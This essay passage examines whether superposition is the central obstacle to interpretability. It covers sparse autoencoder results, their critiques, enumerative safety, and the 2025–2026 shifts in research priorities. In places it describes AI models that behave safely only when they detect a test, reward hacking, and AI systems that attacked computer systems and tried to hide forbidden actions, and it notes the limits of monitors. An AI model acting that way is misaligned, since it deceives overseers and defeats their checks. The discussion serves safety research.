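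To score a dictionary, they took each true direction, found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaged these values. A perfect dictionary scores 1. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost perfectly, which surprised the researchers. The penalty could vary by a factor of about ten, and the dictionary could be up to eight times larger than necessary, with only slightly worse recovery.

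This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. But the data contained only twice as many features as dimensions, and the researchers built it from sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure the autoencoder is designed to find.

An autoencoder can also find the right feature directions but get the features' strengths wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features of strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, while the other two share one in opposite directions, so the activations are (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with the correct directions returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce the activations exactly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. For autoencoders without an L1 penalty,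 Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery generally fails unless the features are so sparse that almost no input contains two of them.

### An unclear result on a language model

Sharkey and colleagues tried three ways to estimate how many directions to look for in a real network, all of which had worked on the artificial data. If a dictionary is too large, some of its units should never activate. At the right size, the loss should stay flat over a range of penalties. Dictionaries of different sizes should agree with each other once they are large enough, because there is only one correct set of directions to find among many incorrect ones.

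They applied these tests to the feed-forward layers of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. No unit died even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400 directions for a layer of 1,024 neurons. The loss had no clear optimum. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, where 1 would mean they contained the same directions. Random directions would score only about 0.14 against the largest dictionary, so the autoencoders had probably found something consistent, but far less than on the artificial data.

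The researchers listed several possible reasons, including dictionaries that were too small, too little training, noise, and the absence of consistent features in the model. One of them later reviewed the work and strongly suspected too little training. They had also divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each coefficient and made good settings harder to find. The report's very tentative estimate of over 100,000 features drew more attention than it deserved, and its author came to regret publishing a specific number.

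A small update in April 2023 reported results from a tiny model with only 64 neurons in the layer studied. These results looked much more like those on artificial data, and suggested that the layer had at least 512 features.

### From one layer to Claude

Two groups then obtained much clearer results on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported that the directions found by sparse autoencoders scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than those from other methods, such as principal component analysis. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 directions.

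In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they set that direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

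In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the directions were dead, compared with 2% in the smallest. By the first of Sharkey and colleagues' tests, this would mean the layer has roughly 12 million features, the number of directions still in use. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead directions, and they say their list of features is incomplete. The share of dead directions therefore depends on how the dictionary was trained as well as on the model.

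### Doubts in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had not helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple linear probes did better, including on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then lowered the method's priority. The result shows that the dictionaries omit or scatter information that matters for a real task, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because probes have the advantage of labelled examples.

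The L1 penalty can produce errors of this kind even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a layer represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a dog gives (1, 1). With the two correct directions, a dog has coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. If the dictionary replaces the dog direction with (0.71, 0.71), a dog needs only one coefficient, and the penalty falls to 1.41. The "animal" direction then responds to every animal except dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, the autoencoder divides one feature of the network among several narrower directions. A larger dictionary might, for example, have separate directions for different kinds of dog. Barez and colleagues list both among the method's failure modes, along with duplicate directions and dictionaries that change from one training run to the next.

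Researchers can check for missing features in the Othello model, where linear probes recover the state of the board almost perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, a forum report from March 2024, describes an autoencoder that missed most of these known features. Board features may be a hard case, since many are present at once and the sparsity penalty favours rare features.

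The most troubling results come from comparisons with random dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders whose directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder is trained. When these autoencoders' reconstructions replaced a language model's activations, the model's predictions were only modestly worse than with fully trained autoencoders. When the directions could move slightly, the results were about as good as with full training, and sometimes better. On a test that detects concepts from five units, the autoencoders with fixed directions scored only 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones.

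One likely reason is that the rest of the autoencoder still learns when each unit should activate, so a unit can respond to a real concept even if the direction it uses to rebuild the activations is arbitrary. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions a network uses, although trained dictionaries do find the true directions on artificial data.

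### Why readable directions don't prove superposition

Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries contained many interpretable directions for a layer of only 512 neurons. That count alone does not show that the layer has more features than dimensions, because the researchers choose how many directions a dictionary contains, and a larger dictionary can split the same features more finely.

Dictionary learning can also find too many directions in a layer without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only "red" and "square", each on its own axis, and some inputs are red, some are square and some are both. The sparsity penalty favours a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), for red squares, because using one direction for them incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The result looks like superposition, with three interpretable, overlapping directions in two dimensions, but the third direction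 is only a combination of the layer's two features.

An interpretable direction also doesn't have to be something the network learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that, on an automated test, dictionaries from untrained transformers were about as interpretable as those from trained ones, across model sizes and layers. Even a random network preserves some of the structure of text, and a dictionary can pick up that structure without showing what training added.

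Changing the activations along a direction is a better test, because it shows whether later layers respond. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is a convincing example. But this test can't show how many features the network represents either. If researchers pushed the activations of the two-neuron layer along the direction for red squares, the network would behave as if it had seen a red square, even though it represents only "red" and "square".

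## Is superposition the central obstacle?

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition to explain why one neuron responds to cats and cars, but they also wanted to be able to say with confidence that an AI system will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought superposition was an obstacle to the most promising method for doing so, and many researchers came to agree. But by the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had turned to more immediate problems, and one of the discoverers of the car circuit had decided that superposition was the wrong explanation for it.

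### The argument from a complete list

Ordinary testing can't show that a model will never do something. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 prompts will miss the problem 99% of the time, yet if people send the model a billion prompts a day, it will misbehave about 1,000 times a day. Elhage and colleagues hoped to examine the model's parts as well as its answers. Their argument has three steps:

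1. To claim that a model never does something, researchers have to make a claim about everything inside it, so they need a list of all its features.
2. If the features are in superposition, the neurons don't provide this list, and researchers can't find the features by removing known directions one at a time.
3. The strongest safety claims therefore require a solution to superposition, meaning any method that lists all the features.

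The second step depends on the angle between the features. In the two-neuron layer that represents features A and B at right angles, 45 degrees off the axes, a researcher who has found A can subtract the part of every activation vector that lies along A. This leaves B unchanged, and B is then the only feature left to find.

With three features 120 degrees apart, the same procedure loses information. Subtracting the part along A leaves a single line, on which B has the value 0.87 and C the value −0.87. B and C now cancel whenever they are equally strong, which they didn't before. If the researcher takes the remaining line to be B and subtracts that too, nothing is left, and the researcher never finds C.

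Researchers call the overall aim enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues credit Nelson Elhage with recognising its importance and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author, with developing it. They also hoped it would help with dangers nobody had thought to test for, since a researcher going through a complete list of features would come across ones they weren't looking for.

Elhage and colleagues did not expect a safe model to have no unpleasant features. A model that understands novels or recognises fraud has to represent deception, so it may well have a harmless "deceptive behavior" feature. To show that a model is safe, researchers would need a subtler claim, for example that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, and the claim would have to hold for every input. In the toy models, features that often occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions,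 so a researcher could study one narrow type of input without worrying much about interference. But Elhage and colleagues thought such partial accounts were unlikely to be enough for safety.

The first step is too strong if it covers every claim about what a model will never do. A model without an internet connection will never send an email, whatever its features are. Elhage and colleagues called a complete list of features part of the most promising path they could see, not the only one. Their argument applies best to models that are free to act and capable of harm.

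### How the view spread

Outside researchers whose comments appeared with the 2022 paper took superposition seriously from the start. Tom McGrath called it "a phenomenon that may be central to interpretability research". Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing thought the work was plausibly very important for training more interpretable models. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote that the paper's strategic picture had inspired their experiments with sparse autoencoders. They were a friendly audience, because Elhage and colleagues had invited comments from people they had already discussed their early results with.

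In 2023, after sparse autoencoders had produced their first clear results on language models, Chris Olah said he was very optimistic about superposition and now considered it "primarily an engineering problem — hard, but less fundamental risk". AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, quotes this remark in an article on polysemantic neurons. The article presents superposition as the apparent cause of such neurons and mentions chance collisions only in a footnote, but it also reports that researchers such as Ryan Greenblatt doubt how useful sparse autoencoders are. An Anthropic information sheet for the public has a section called "Overcoming the Challenge of Superposition", which begins by introducing a key obstacle to understanding AI models.

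In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that most neurons Anthropic examined in language models were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". He wrote that superposition turned out to be a central problem in language models, much worse than in vision, and that it "blocked progress for a while" until sparse autoencoders offered a way forward.

Amodei's essay is good evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believed, but it isn't independent evidence that they were right, because he co-wrote the 2022 paper. He also reported that they had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may have a billion or more. They would then have found at most about 3% of the features, and probably less, since many of the directions in their largest dictionary were dead.

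### The same features, connected differently

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. Suppose two models each have a feature h for harmful requests, a feature t for signs of a test, and a feature r that makes the model refuse. In the first model, r = h. In the second,

r = ReLU(h + t − 1)

| Request | r in the first model | r in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, during a test | 1 | 1 |
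| Harmful, in ordinary use | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, during a test | 0 | 0 |

Two models could have identical lists of features even if the second refuses harmful requests only when it detects a test. Researchers could discover this only by examining the connections between features, and there may be a great many to check. Two layers with 30 million features each have 900 trillion possible connections between them.

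Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, since their example of a useful claim was about circuits. They can reply that a list is only the first step, but that researchers can't describe a circuit in words until they know what its parts mean. Researchers have read some circuits this way. Amodei describes one in which a "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which then combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". AISafety.info mentions SHIFT, a 2024 method that uses sparse autoencoders to find the computations in small language models. But Amodei says Anthropic had found only a few circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

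Finding every feature is a harder problem for the 2022 argument. Dictionary learning can find a feature only if it is active somewhere in the data. In the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, a feature present on one token in a billion would have appeared about eight times. A feature that responds to a secret password might not have appeared at all.

A model might not yet have a dangerous plan when researchers list its features. The forum essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger on this point. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have planned for one, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model could work out a plan when the chance arises, using features that look harmless on the list.

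### Tools that work without a list

Researchers can often answer a specific question about a model without knowing most of its features. For example, AI systems sometimes get a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that detect the behaviour as it happens. Goodfire needed to find only this signal.

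Other methods don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods.

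Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggests that a company that discovered deception in one of its models would probably have found it by ordinary prompting.

Defenders of the 2022 argument can reply that a probe detects only what someone thought to look for, so it offers little protection against unforeseen dangers. Written descriptions of activations are less limited in this way, but they can leave things out and their training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so they can help find problems but can't show that there are none.

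Methods that don't need a list of features can also mislead. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. Their criticism also applies to methods that list features, so it doesn't favour either side.

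These tools are weakest at supporting claims that something is absent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and someone who only questioned the models would have concluded that it was gone. Looking inside the models was therefore useful, as the 2022 argument implies, but Shone and Dunlap did so using the models' own neurons, without a list of features.

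### The right features, or all of them

Researchers struggled to find the board state in the Othello model because they described discs as black and white rather than "mine" and "theirs". Superposition wasn't the obstacle, since the model had more than enough dimensions to represent the board.

A search for deception could fail for the same reason. A complete list of the features that represent the Othello board does not have to include "black", because the model can work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A model might likewise represent what is true, what the user believes and what it is about to say, and deceive the user through the relation between the three. If so, a researcher who looked for a "deceptive behavior" feature would not find one.

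*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a broader version of this objection. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising danger. Worrying high-level properties, such as the ability to hack or a model's awareness of its own situation, depend on many ordinary features. A model's awareness of its situation might involve features for the date, the location and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. The essay also criticises researchers for wanting to list all the features without having agreed on what a feature is.

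Elhage and colleagues could answer that a complete list would include the ingredients of deception even if it had no entry for deception itself, and that researchers could then study how the ingredients combine. This is a fair reply, but it means abandoning the simplest version of enumerative safety, in which someone checks a list for bad entries. Researchers would also need to know which combinations to look for, so the method would protect less well against dangers nobody has imagined.

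### Explanations too long to read

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, doubt that a full explanation is possible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could explain what the model does, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so large. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

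Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that a short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and they think AI researchers should likewise start from large-scale patterns. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and change those patterns to control a model. Hendrycks has worked on this approach himself, and they report that he and others have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

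However, an explanation of a network could be a searchable list of features and connections, which people would consult the way engineers look up the parts of an airliner, without remembering them all. Reading a billion features at one a minute would take a person more than 8,000 working years, so an AI system would have to do most of the reading. Anthropic already uses AI to label features. The safety claim would then depend on the quality of those labels, which is a serious weakness because GPT-4 explained few of GPT-2's neurons well in 2023.

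A philosophical reply comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, it makes sense to ask how faithfully a proposed explanation fits a model. But a faithful explanation could still be far too long for anyone to use.

The comparison with weather also weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's case. A forecast gives probabilities, and no meteorologist would promise that it will never rain on a certain date. If risks lie in unusual cases, large-scale patterns are a poor basis for a claim about all cases. Their approach may be the better way to make models safer in practice, but it doesn't provide the assurance that Elhage and colleagues wanted.

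### Perhaps the neurons were readable

Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, made the most direct challenge to the second step of the argument in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says they misread the circuit. They had thought that later neurons would read the car signal back out from among the dog neurons. He now concludes that no later neuron does, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Because the car circuit was the main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, this removes much of the support for superposition in that model.

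Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, blames the messy neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. He trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the amount of data and the model size the same. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version of the layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars, but they didn't combine unrelated things. If a shortage of neurons led networks to mix unrelated features, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most.

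A neuron's activation has two "poles", positive and negative. Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and then gained related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

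Shone and Dunlap's work gives some support. They report that a language model's neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

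The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the head of OpenAI took a particular interest in Cammarata's research during talks with Goodfire. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. His percentages depend on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what he counts as one job. Strong activations made the SoLU neurons look cleaner than they were, and the same could be true here. It is also easier to call two meanings related after seeing how the neuron developed.

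Such results also depend on the texts researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarizes Goodfire's evidence, including a test in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters then notes that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. A neuron with one clear role in ordinary text may behave differently in those situations, and activations that hardly affect the average loss may matter on rare inputs.

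If Cammarata is right, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than researchers believed, and listing a model's parts is a more realistic aim. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to give up that aim, whereas Cammarata thinks they could pursue it by reading the neurons. Even so, if 2% to 4% of a million poles had no known function, that would leave 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained, too many to support a claim about everything in the model. The residual stream may also still carry more features than it has dimensions, even if the neurons are readable, because all the layers together have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

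### New priorities in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, leading researchers were reconsidering what the field should try to do. In January, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out the field's unsolved problems. Sharkey and Chughtai's more than two dozen co-authors included Nanda, Martin Wattenberg and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In April, Amodei, though optimistic, asked what people would do with a complete set of concepts and circuits, writing "So what?" His goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is much less than showing that a model will never deceive anyone.

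Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and described a broader change in December. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) wrote that over the past year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team would choose problems that suited its skills and measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on this decision was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

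Measurable tasks, such as testing how often a tool detects a known problem, make it harder for researchers to fool themselves with attractive but useless explanations. But they exclude the kind of claim that motivated the 2022 argument, because no experiment can measure whether a model would behave well on every possible input. A team that works only on measurable tasks will therefore tend not to study that question, even if someone could eventually answer it.

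Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working well enough that Anthropic already uses monitors based on it.

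The shift also reflects how models have changed. People can partly check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the models when they did.

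Anthropic conceded with this decision that interpretability can be useful for safety long before anyone has a complete list of features, and that researchers are unlikely to finish the list in time for the problems the company faces now. So superposition is not the central obstacle to everything researchers want from interpretability. But the decision is about what to work on, and it isn't evidence that models represent fewer features than Elhage and colleagues believed.

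It also does not provide another way to show that a model will never do something. Lindsey says the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A monitor that caught 99% of failures would still miss ten a day if the model misbehaved 1,000 times a day.
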